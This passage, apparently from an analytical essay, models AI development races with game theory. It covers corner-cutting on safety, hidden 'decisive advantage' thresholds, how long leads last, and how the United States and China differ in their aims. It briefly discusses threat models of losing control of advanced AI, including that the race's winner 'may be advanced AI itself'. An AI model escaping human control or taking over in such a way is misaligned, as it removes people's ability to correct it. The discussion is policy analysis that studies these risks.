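| 7.5 percent | 3.6 | 2.7 years |
| 9 percent | 3.4 | 6.1 years |
| 12 percent | 3.1 | Any lag |

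Firms can tolerate a longer lag when the hazard is higher, because a breach would start a more dangerous race. At a hazard of 6 percent a year, keeping a system secret for a year makes pacing unsustainable. With any lag, racing is also an equilibrium at every hazard in the table, including 12 percent.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, observe their internal systems. This version of the model assumes that unreleased systems are harmless, so it shows how secrecy affects trust but leaves out accidents inside the laboratory.

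### How much of the haste comes from the prize

If competitors gamble because there is a final prize, removing it should slow them down. Gan's model of three AI laboratories gives a rough idea of how much. In the model, reaching the finish line a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating that rival to a commercial prize by 2.5. A catastrophe caused by any laboratory destroys the profits of all three.

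Under a common rule that maximizes their joint profits, the laboratories take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe on the way falls from 75 to 6 percent. They slow down by using 0.06 percent of their computing power, instead of 50 percent, to make systems more capable, while continuing safety research.

Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger for a laboratory to accept it. Under a common rule, the month would be worth accepting if it lowered the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which is just enough to offset receiving profits later. A racing laboratory would require a reduction of about 8.3 points. Discounting again accounts for 0.25 points of this, and the shared hazard accounts for 0.5, because each laboratory counts only its own third of the losses its speed may cause. The contest for the prize accounts for the remaining 7.5 points.

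To estimate each force's effect on the chance of catastrophe, Gan removes them one at a time. Removing the contest first lowers the chance from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement under a common rule. If he first makes each laboratory count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the improvement. The order matters because the two forces reinforce each other: a laboratory that ignores two thirds of the damage from its speed responds more strongly to every reward for speed, including the prize.

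The contest matters less if the technology is less dangerous. When Gan recalculates the model with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the improvement if he removes it first and 20 percent if he removes it second. The average of the two is 44 percent, compared with 65 percent in the more dangerous case.

These figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories put half their computing power into more capable systems. Discounting and the shared hazard explain little of that haste, so the contest has to explain the rest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest makes the laboratories race at the assumed speed.

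The danger in Gan's model also ends at a fixed level of capability, so his laboratories can slow down, build up safety knowledge and eventually get past the dangerous period. In an endless race, the danger may continue. When Gan removes the contest, arriving first brings no competitive advantage, but in an endless race each competitor's income still depends on its position, which the term β represents in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The fall from 75 to 12 percent is therefore probably a best case for the effect of removing the finish line.

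In Gan's model, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, a laboratory achieves little by slowing down alone. If one laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of their computing devoted to capabilities from 50 percent to only 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Gan expects that the White House Accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

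### Agreeing on restraint and checking it

Competitors that want to slow down together must first agree on terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that a long future makes this harder, even though it makes an agreement easier to enforce. A government that expects to live with the terms for decades has more reason to hold out for better ones. In a technology race, for example, the leader may want everyone to stop where they are, while the follower may want to catch up first. Each may prefer racing a little longer to accepting the other's terms. Fearon thinks his theory may explain the early Cold War arms competition better than theories that consider only enforcement.

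Competitors that do reach an agreement also have to detect a breach in time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. In his example, a country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. Advancing secretly without an answer from the other is worth 3.2. A country therefore has no reason to cheat if the chance of timely detection is at least

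(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 0.32.

This is the same fraction as in the laboratory game, with the chance of detection in place of patience. Detection doesn't need to be certain, because the loss from being caught is more than twice the gain from cheating successfully.

Monitoring also costs money, and it has to become more intensive as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later advances faster. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that made no further progress, but after two years it would need only 5.7 months. The visible gap between the countries is unchanged, but the leader has less than half as long to discover a breach and respond. In the example, after 18.9 months adequate monitoring costs more than the countries would gain from the pause. If monitoring costs half as much,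 they can keep the agreement going until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, they can't sustain it at all. Even when they can sustain the agreement, it is still also an equilibrium for both countries to race.

The time is shorter still when the rivals are more alike. If the two countries have equal capabilities, any secret advance immediately puts one of them ahead. Whether they can sustain a pause then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a six-month lead is enough, the pause fails from the start. If it takes a twelve-month lead, the countries can sustain the pause for about a year, provided they both know this.

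## The case that a decisive line exists but cannot be seen

Whether Gan's two equally capable countries can sustain a pause depends on how large a lead would be decisive, and real governments don't know that. People who believe in a decisive line that nobody can see may conclude that any step forward could decide the race, and that competitors must therefore treat every step as the deciding one.

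### What a decisive advantage would be

The idea comes from Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*. In *Superintelligence* (2014), which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, he says a competitor has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". Getting rich or capturing most of a market would be far from enough.

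Explanations of how a lead could grow so large usually start with AI that improves AI. Once systems can do AI research, each generation helps build a better one sooner, so a laboratory that reaches this point a few months early may be far ahead by the time its rivals reach it. This feedback is often called an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows what level of capability would start it, so even the laboratory about to cross the line may not know it is close.

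Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays have reportedly been influential in US policy circles, predicts that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares this advantage to the one in the Gulf War, when a US-led coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead in the conflict.

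Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing from four premises: building AGI soon is feasible; whoever controls it while rivals don't will have a decisive advantage; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage; and some rival is already racing or probably will. They add that the target could be any AI powerful enough to bring a decisive advantage, not only AGI.

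American officials have used similar language. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump as declaring in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Neither statement names the achievement that would end the race. One could infer from such statements that every step therefore deserves a sprint, but that claim doesn't appear in them.

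The same paper quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that this reasoning could lead officials to accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" over AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival, much as some people in the Cold War preferred risking nuclear war to losing.

### Patent races that end at random

Economists modelled races with an unpredictable finish long before anyone worried about AI. In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, several identical firms compete for one innovation. Each makes a single investment at the start, which buys it a constant chance h of making the discovery in each unit of time. However long the firms have searched, the discovery is no closer than on the first day. The first to make it takes the whole prize, and the chance that this is firm 1 is its share of the total:

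h₁/(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ).

Loury finds that each firm invests less when more firms compete, although the discovery comes sooner on average.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, get the opposite result by changing one assumption, so that firms keep paying for research until one succeeds. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, sets out both models and shows that a firm in Lee and Wilde's model speeds up until the cost of slightly more speed equals the prize minus the value of still being in the race. More rivals lower the value of still being in the race, so each firm works faster.

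This example assumes no discounting, a prize worth 100 and costs that quadruple when a firm doubles its speed. When a third firm joins two others, each firm works 6 percent more slowly in Loury's model and 20 percent faster in Lee and Wilde's. Each firm's expected total spending falls in both models, from 12.5 to 11.1 in Loury's and, because the race ends sooner, from 16.7 to 13.3 in Lee and Wilde's. Speed probably matters more for safety than total spending does. AI laboratories pay for much of their staff and computing as they go, which is closer to Lee and Wilde's assumption, though data centres are a large cost up front.

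In both models, a firm works at the same rate from beginning to end, because no moment looks closer to the finish than any other. Firms that know how many stages remain can instead increase their effort near the end. Vickers also works out a race of this kind, in which the first of two firms to complete three stages wins. If the firms stay level, each works 20 percent harder with two stages left than with three, and more than twice as hard with one left.

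Vickers, like Fudenberg and colleagues, objects that the constant-chance models don't really describe races. In these models, a firm's past research has no effect on its chance of success tomorrow, so nobody can be ahead. This assumption fits AI poorly, because laboratories build on their earlier systems, though it may suit a search in which failures teach nothing.

The constant-chance models also assume that each firm's luck is independent. If AI starts to improve itself at some unknown level of capability, that level is probably about the same for everyone, and whichever firm is ahead at that point will reach it first. Vickers adds a parameter for how closely the firms' uncertainties are related. A firm that works 10 percent harder than its only rival wins 52 percent of the time if their uncertainties are unrelated, and 72 percent if the parameter is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Small differences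 in speed, including those gained by skipping precautions, therefore matter more when the hidden line is in the same place for everyone. But related uncertainties also make the firms partly duplicate each other's work, so the prize takes longer to arrive at any given level of effort. Vickers finds that, with a fixed number of firms, the net effect can be to speed them up or slow them down.

Vickers also describes a race in which competitors know how far apart they are but not how far away the finish is, which is very close to the situation that believers in a hidden line describe. He could show that an equilibrium exists, but not what the competitors would do in it.

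### When the lead itself is the finish line

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any one level of technology would be decisive. They write that many advocates of racing seem to imagine a capability level that would let a country dominate rivals at every lower level, including the one just below. Dominance may instead require a large gap, so that a country at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but perhaps not one at level 29.

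Vickers solved a race with this kind of finish, which he calls a tug-of-war. The first of two firms to get a set number of stages ahead wins the prize, and the chance of completing a stage depends on current effort. For a race that takes a lead of at least four stages to win, the table shows each firm's effort as a percentage of its effort when the two are level.

| Lead, in stages | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Chance that the leader completes the next stage |
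|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 percent |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 67 percent |
| 2 | 50 | 12.5 | 80 percent |
| 3 | 12.5 | 1.6 | 89 percent |

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, likewise find that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that both make more as the gap narrows. If some of that effort comes from skipping safety work, the pressure to skip it is greatest when competitors are level and falls as one moves ahead. Real competitors may ease off less than the model predicts. In Zizzo's laboratory test of the model, *Racing with uncertainty*, leaders didn't invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and a widening gap did not turn the race into a near-monopoly. Secrecy can also keep a follower in the race. Fudenberg and colleagues show that if firms see each other's progress only after a delay, a follower may be able to catch up before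 the leader responds.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build a lead partly so that it can "cash in" some of that lead by doing extra safety work. A leader that knew how large a gap would be decisive could work out how much of its lead it could spare. A leader that doesn't know may keep far more than it needs, or spend on safety work the months that would have made its lead decisive.

### What a hidden line does to the reward for cutting corners

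A laboratory's incentive to skip a safety test depends on whether it can see the line, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a prize of 100 goes to whichever laboratory is ahead when the decisive step arrives, and skipping a test raises a laboratory's chance of being ahead at the current step by 0.2. If the laboratory knows that this step is the line, its expected gain from skipping the test is 0.2 × 100 = 20. If it knows only that each step has a 10 percent chance of being the line, the expected gain is 0.1 × 20 = 2.

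What the laboratory does then depends on the expected loss from skipping a test, measured in the same units as the prize.

| Expected loss per skipped test | Tests skipped if the line is known | Tests skipped if the line is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, at the line | One at every step, about ten in all |
| 5 | One, at the line | None |
| 25 | None | None |

A hidden line therefore deters a moderately dangerous shortcut, but a laboratory will take a slightly dangerous one repeatedly. With a hidden line, it expects to take the shortcut at ten steps and gain 2 at each. The total expected gain of 20 is the same as with a visible line, but the laboratory expects to bear the loss ten times instead of once. If a loss of 1 represents a 1 percent chance of a disaster with a loss of 100, the chance of disaster rises from 1 percent with a visible line to about 9 percent with a hidden one. If a rival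 skips the same tests, their gains cancel out and both have taken the risk without gaining an advantage.

A competitor that treats every step as if it were the last uses 20 in this calculation when the right figure is 2. Someone who believes in a decisive line might answer that world domination, or avoiding domination by somebody else, is worth far more than 100. With a prize of 1,000, skipping a test gains 20 at every step even if the line is hidden. But the loss from a disaster that destroyed everything would also exceed 100. The larger prize favours cutting corners only if the competitor's expected loss rises by less, which could happen if it regards defeat as nearly as bad as catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues' enmity parameter measures the same attitude.

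A laboratory's beliefs about where the line is also affect whether it cuts corners. Suppose it is sure that the line lies somewhere in the next ten steps, with each equally likely. Each uneventful step makes the line more likely to be at the next one, so the gain from skipping a test rises from 2 at the first step to 4 at the sixth, 10 at the ninth and 20 at the tenth. With an expected loss of 5, the laboratory is careful for six steps, is indifferent at the seventh and cuts corners at the last three. A laboratory that doubts whether a line exists becomes more careful as uneventful steps accumulate. If it starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a line exists, and any such line has a 10 percent chance of arriving at each step, after ten uneventful steps it should put the chance that a line exists at about 26 percent.

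So far we have assumed that a skipped test helps only at the current step. If the lead it brings lasts two steps, the line has a 19 percent chance of arriving while the lead holds, and the gain rises from 2 to 3.8. A three-step lead raises the gain to 5.4, enough to justify an expected loss of 5. A permanent lead restores the full gain of 20. The case for racing towards a hidden line therefore depends heavily on how long leads last.

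### How long leads last

One way to measure leads in AI is by how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match the best closed ones. Using an index of overall capability, the research group Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. An estimate it made before then was three months. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the best Chinese model about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model about six months behind.

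Estimates of how far open models lag vary with the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public data, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Epoch's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, finds a longer lag in cybersecurity than the overall average. *What comes next with open models* puts the gap at 6 to 18 months throughout the history of open models.

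Once a capability is free to download, its first developer no longer has it alone, so these lags roughly limit how long a lead over everyone else can last. Closed rivals may catch up sooner. The comparisons leave out unreleased systems that laboratories use internally, so the leaders' true advantage could be larger.

In the invented example, suppose each step takes a month and a lead lasts four months. Skipping a test is worth 6.9 if each month has a 10 percent chance of being decisive, but only 0.8 if the chance is 1 percent. So a four-month lead can justify serious risks only to someone who thinks the line is probably quite near.

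Furman, an economist at Harvard, doubts that a decisive line exists. Interviewed in *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), he compares leading AI systems to cars whose top speed rises from 300 to 500 miles an hour. A few racing drivers care about the difference, but most people would manage with 100. Customers can also switch between AI products easily, whereas a social network was hard to leave because everyone else was on it. Furman expects the United States and China to keep copying each other's discoveries. He makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where "the second best just may not work". Epoch also found a longer lag in cybersecurity, so the general averages may be least reassuring where a lead matters most.

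Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that electricity, cars and computers made Edison, Ford and Gates rich but barely changed the balance of power between countries. All developed countries now have all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, since countries without it had slightly worse planes but were not helpless. In his view, AI has a single critical point only if a system that crosses some threshold can rapidly improve itself without limit.

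Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that followers can deliberately shorten a lead by training their systems on the outputs of a better one or by stealing the model itself. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, where the highest level would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A country that feared imminent defeat might also sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres.

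Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want a system of deterrence in which no country tries to build superintelligence because others would wreck the attempt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such a system might buy time, but warn that one country could fire missiles at a rival's data centre because it wrongly believed the rival was training a dangerously advanced system there. That mistake is easier to make when it is harder to tell where the line is.

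### If progress compounds

People who expect an intelligence explosion can reasonably reply to this evidence that the same lag in months can mean very different gaps in capability. A competitor four months behind has about 80 percent of the leader's capability if capability doubles every year, but only about 6 percent if it doubles every month. Followers could therefore keep trailing by four months, as they have so far, while the gap in capability became overwhelming. The histories of electricity and cars offer little evidence about this, because neither technology did the research for its own next version.

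For a four-month lead to equal the 20 to 30 years in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison, however, military technology would have to advance 60 to 90 times as fast as it did then. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down. At that pace, four months would bring a little over three years of progress, though MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider much faster acceleration possible.

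In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues from historical cases that a competitor could win decisively without a sudden jump in capability, though he presents this as at best "one argument among many". The decisive line would be harder to see if progress were gradual, because no dramatic event would mark it.

Evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development is mixed. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind saw no significant acceleration in its progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called self-improvement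 a major factor in its recent gains. Both accounts could be true if AI is contributing more of the progress while the total rate holds steady, which could happen if further improvements are getting harder to find.

Even with a huge lead, the winner would have to overcome other countries' weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Fearon's argument that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a decisive advantage also requires the winner to keep control of its AI. The faster a lead grows, the less certain it is that anyone would keep control and benefit from winning. In an intelligence explosion, each system would help build its successor before anyone had understood it, and Alexander thinks developers would have almost no chance to correct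 mistakes.

To show how these doubts affect the decision to race, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a game between two countries. They start with the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind:

- Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race.
- If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

With a payoff of 4 for racing alone and 2 when both countries race, racing is better whatever the other country does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the first payoff to 3, because the lead may not prove decisive, and the second to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe. Only the order of the payoffs matters. A country that expects its rival to hold back now gains nothing by racing, though one that is certain its rival will race still does better to race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no country can be certain of this, and that a country that starts racing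 makes its rival more likely to join in.

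## The case that the rivals are not running the same race

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised game, a country does better by racing only if it expects its rival to race. On the fourth view, this expectation is often wrong. The competitors may want different things, and calling the situation a race makes each one prepare for a rival that may not be racing.

### When care is the best answer to care

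Suppose two competitors each decide whether to be careful or to rush, which means cutting corners to go faster. The table shows what one of them earns.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 4 | 1 |
| Rush | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a laboratory earned more by cutting corners whatever the other did. Here a competitor gains from rushing only if its rival rushes too. If it thinks the rival will rush with probability p, it expects

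4(1 − p) + 1p = 4 − 3p

from being careful and

3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p

from rushing. Being careful is better as long as p is below one half. At 40 percent, care is worth 2.8 and rushing 2.6. At 60 percent, care is worth 2.2 and rushing 2.4. So if both competitors would prefer to be careful but each wrongly puts the chance at 60 percent, both rush and earn 2 instead of 4.

This game is called a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who suspects that another will leave has a reason to leave first. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied the story to states deciding whether to arm.

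Jervis thinks the fear of exploitation is the main driver of such competitions. In the example, if a careful competitor gets −10 instead of 1 when its rival rushes, it will rush whenever it thinks the rival is more than about 8 percent likely to do so. If it gets 1.8, it will stay careful up to a likelihood of 83 percent.

Belief in a decisive advantage therefore matters even if no such advantage exists. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that a China with superintelligence could disable American nuclear forces and keep the United States permanently subservient. Someone who expects this to follow from losing the race might rush even if he is 90 percent sure China will be careful.

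### How a mistaken belief confirms itself

Game theory usually assumes that the players agree on what game they are playing, even if they don't know everything about each other. P. G. Bennett dropped this assumption in 1977 by proposing hypergames. *Hypergames 101* explains that each player in a hypergame has its own payoff table and may be wrong about the other's preferences or available choices. Giesen and Bennett used the idea to study decisions in the oil shipping business in *Aristotle's fallacy* (1979).

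Suppose the payoffs are those in the table, but one competitor, A, wrongly believes that its rival, B, would get 5 for rushing against a careful opponent. A concludes that B will rush whatever A does, so A rushes. B is careful because it expected A to be careful, and gets 1. B then rushes as well, to get 2, and A sees what it predicted. Closer monitoring of B would not reveal the mistake, because rushing out of fear looks the same as rushing out of ambition. A could test its belief by being careful and making sure B knew it, but if A were right about B, A would get only 1.

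A planner can also make this mistake by leaving out an option. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the results if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. It recommended building but left out the possibility that neither country would build, which corresponds to the 4 in the table above.

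Such beliefs are hard to correct because many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe, which Jervis calls the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain wanted a large navy to protect its shipping. Its foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, but that no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. He overlooked the German colonies and overseas trade that the British navy could seize.

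According to Jervis, a government that thinks its peaceful aims are obvious will see no innocent reason for others to object to its weapons. In 1949 US Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth".

Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. If Chinese officials see Amodei's proposal for slower progress that way, it could make them more suspicious even if he meant it sincerely.

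The two governments have also drawn different lessons from the same AI model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1, released in January 2025, on reduced-performance Nvidia chips that complied with US export controls. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, find that American officials treated R1 as evidence that the controls leaked and needed tightening, while Chinese state media treated it as evidence that the controls had failed and that Chinese firms should innovate on their own. Liu and Widder describe a cycle in which officials use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof of the race.

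### How a small doubt can make everyone arm

Two countries can also end up in an arms race without either making a mistake. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two countries that each decide whether to build new weapons without knowing what the other will do. If neither builds, both get 0. A country that doesn't build while its rival does loses d. Building costs a country c, an amount only it knows, and building alone brings a gain of μ. A country whose cost is below μ always builds. Any other country would prefer that neither built.

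If a country expects its rival to build with probability p, it will build when

c ≤ (1 − p)μ + pd.

Suppose d = 10, μ = 0.4, and c is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 8. Then 5 percent of possible countries always build. Facing a 5 percent risk that its rival will build, any country with a cost below 0.88 also prefers to build, which raises the proportion to 11 percent. But each country knows that its rival can reason this way, so the risk is at least 11 percent. That raises the cutoff to 1.46 and the proportion to 18 percent. Further rounds bring it to 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100 percent. Both countries build, although there is a 90 percent chance that neither is among the 5 percent that always build.

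Making the aggressive kind rarer doesn't prevent this. Baliga and Sjöström prove that both countries are certain to build, however small μ is, if

F(c)d ≥ c

for every possible cost, where F(c) is the proportion of countries with a cost of c or less. Costs that are equally likely across the whole range satisfy this condition. But suppose 5 percent of countries always build and nearly all the others have costs between 6 and 8. The cutoff of 0.88 then adds hardly anyone, and the chain of suspicion stops. The result needs enough countries with costs in between, each willing to build against a slightly smaller risk than the next.

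The chain also stops if one country's cost is high enough and everyone knows it. In the example, a country known to have a cost above 0.88 doesn't need to build against a 5 percent risk, and a rival that isn't aggressive then has no reason to build either. One side's aims may therefore be enough to prevent the race if they are peaceful and widely known.

Countries may be able to avoid the race by talking, even if nobody can enforce their promises. This is surprising, because every country wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, the most aggressive countries and the most peaceful ones both send a peaceful message. Countries in between send a hostile one, because they care most about making the same choice as their rival. If both messages are hostile, neither country builds, and if only one is hostile, both build. If both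 are peaceful, each country knows that its rival is not in between, and a peaceful country can accept the small remaining risk that the rival is aggressive.

As aggressive countries become rarer, the chance of an arms race in this equilibrium falls almost to zero, although an aggressive country can still deceive a peaceful one. Baliga and Sjöström cite the 1935 naval agreement, which limited Germany's fleet to 35 percent of Britain's and which Hitler never intended to respect. They add that talk is useful in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Whether talks between AI rivals can help therefore depends on which game they are in.

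### Whether rushing is in a racer's interest

Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people who are racing may have misjudged their own interests. She imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She also compares AI developers to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. In an earlier Time essay, she wrote that the winner of the AI race "may be advanced AI itself".

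Her argument depends on how dangerous rushing is. Suppose winning with a system that works is worth 10, losing to a rival whose system works is worth 2, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. Also suppose that a careful winner's system causes a disaster 10 percent of the time, that a competitor that rushes always beats a careful one, and that two competitors that make the same choice are equally likely to win.

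| What one competitor can expect | Rushed systems fail 60 percent of the time | Rushed systems fail 30 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| It rushes and its rival is careful | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Both rush | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| It is careful and its rival rushes | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The competitors are in a stag hunt if the risk is 60 percent and in a prisoner's dilemma if it is 30 percent, with the change at 46 percent. Two rivals that want the same thing can therefore believe they are in different games just because they disagree about the risk.

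Grace's analogy leaves out the possibility that the soldiers in a rival's horse will attack neighbouring cities too. In the 60 percent column, a competitor that is sure its rival will rush still does better to rush, because the rival's disaster would hit the competitor anyway. So the argument gives competitors a stronger reason not to start a race than to stay out of one that has already started.

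Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could win a lasting victory in a military AI race only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They say officials who mean this by "winning the race" should tell the public, because few people would understand the phrase to mean a war of domination. Without such a victory, they expect a temporary lead to bring only small rewards.

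Arbel and Tokson also argue that a leader may speed up its pursuers by showing what is possible. OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 without explaining much about its methods. The release still showed rivals that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because these technologies depend on factories and experience that are hard to copy.

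They worry most that talk of a race can harm safety, either by creating real pressure to neglect precautions or by giving laboratories an excuse to do so. They quote US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Companies have used the same argument against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would cause America to fall behind China.

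Kahl and Mitre count five races. Four are to build AGI, to use AI in national security, to spread it through the economy, and to supply the chips, data centres and standards that other countries rely on. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both countries should try to avoid. Kahl and Mitre think the United States narrowly leads the race to build AGI but is in a weaker position in the others, so it could reach the frontier first and still lose the broader competition.

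### What the United States and China are pursuing

American officials have described victory in different ways. According to the AI Action Plan, which Arbel and Tokson quote, the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, who said that winning meant 80 percent of the world using American technology. Bessent's concern is superintelligence. Market share gives a country more reason for caution than the other aims do, because a serious accident could drive away its customers.

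Chinese policy puts more weight on using AI. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his April 2026 testimony to a House committee, Chan said that Chinese policymakers aim to improve many industries and services with AI, and that AGI is not their goal. He pointed to the 2017 national AI plan and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative, which cover fields including manufacturing, health care and government services. According to MERICS's *China aims for self-reliance in AI, with Wendy Chang and Antonia Hmaidi*, Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for a national mobilization to achieve self-reliance in AI. China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, and *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the country's goal as integrating AI into 90 percent of its economy by 2030.

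American and Chinese companies also differ in how much they invest. Chan reported that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend more than $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. According to Foreign Affairs, American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 percent.

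These figures could mean that China prefers practical uses of AI, or that it concentrates on them because it lacks the chips to compete for AGI. Chan thinks both policy and constraints play a part. If the constraints matter more, China's aims could change quickly once it had enough chips.

Treating China as a single competitor is also misleading. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, says that Chinese laboratories spend far more effort competing with one another than coordinating against the United States. Alibaba released its models openly to attract cloud customers and DeepSeek did so to attract researchers, so open release, which looks like a national strategy, arose partly from commercial competition. Graylin adds that the state can still direct these firms when it thinks critical interests are at stake.

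Graylin also uses the stag hunt, but in his version the United States hunts the stag of superintelligence alone while China catches hares by putting existing AI to use. The analogy fits poorly because a lone hunter can't catch a stag, while advocates of racing believe one country could build superintelligence by itself. The earlier comparison, in which the stag is a safe outcome that requires care from both sides, fits the problem better.

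### Why different aims may not remove the pressure

Countries that want different things can still threaten each other. Britain wanted to protect its shipping and Germany wanted to protect its colonies, but their navies were still dangerous to each other. VandeHei thinks both the United States and China believe the country with the most powerful AI will set global standards and lead economically and militarily for decades. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) argues that China also wants to dominate, through cheap, open systems that other countries adopt. That aim competes directly with Sacks's goal of an 80 percent share.

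A country that isn't pursuing AGI may still cut corners on safety. Chan cites findings by the US government's AI testing centre and others that Chinese models lag behind American ones in basic safety features, such as resistance to attempts to bypass their restrictions. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese laboratories expect to build on American work on alignment and security. A developer trying to sell cheap systems may decide it can't afford to do that work itself, even if it doesn't care about being first.

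The rivals' aims can also change. Jervis warns that even a state satisfied with the present situation can't bind its future leaders, who may see new opportunities or dangers. China's aims already show signs of changing. Thompson reports that a leaked transcript from May 2026 shows DeepSeek's founder committed to building AGI, and Chorzempa says Moonshot has the same goal. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, quotes a Chinese policy text that calls for exploring "pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence".

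Putting AI to use may be a way of pursuing AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes projects whose developers expect general AI to emerge from systems that learn from the full range of human activity. If they are right, a race to spread AI through the economy is also partly a race for AGI.

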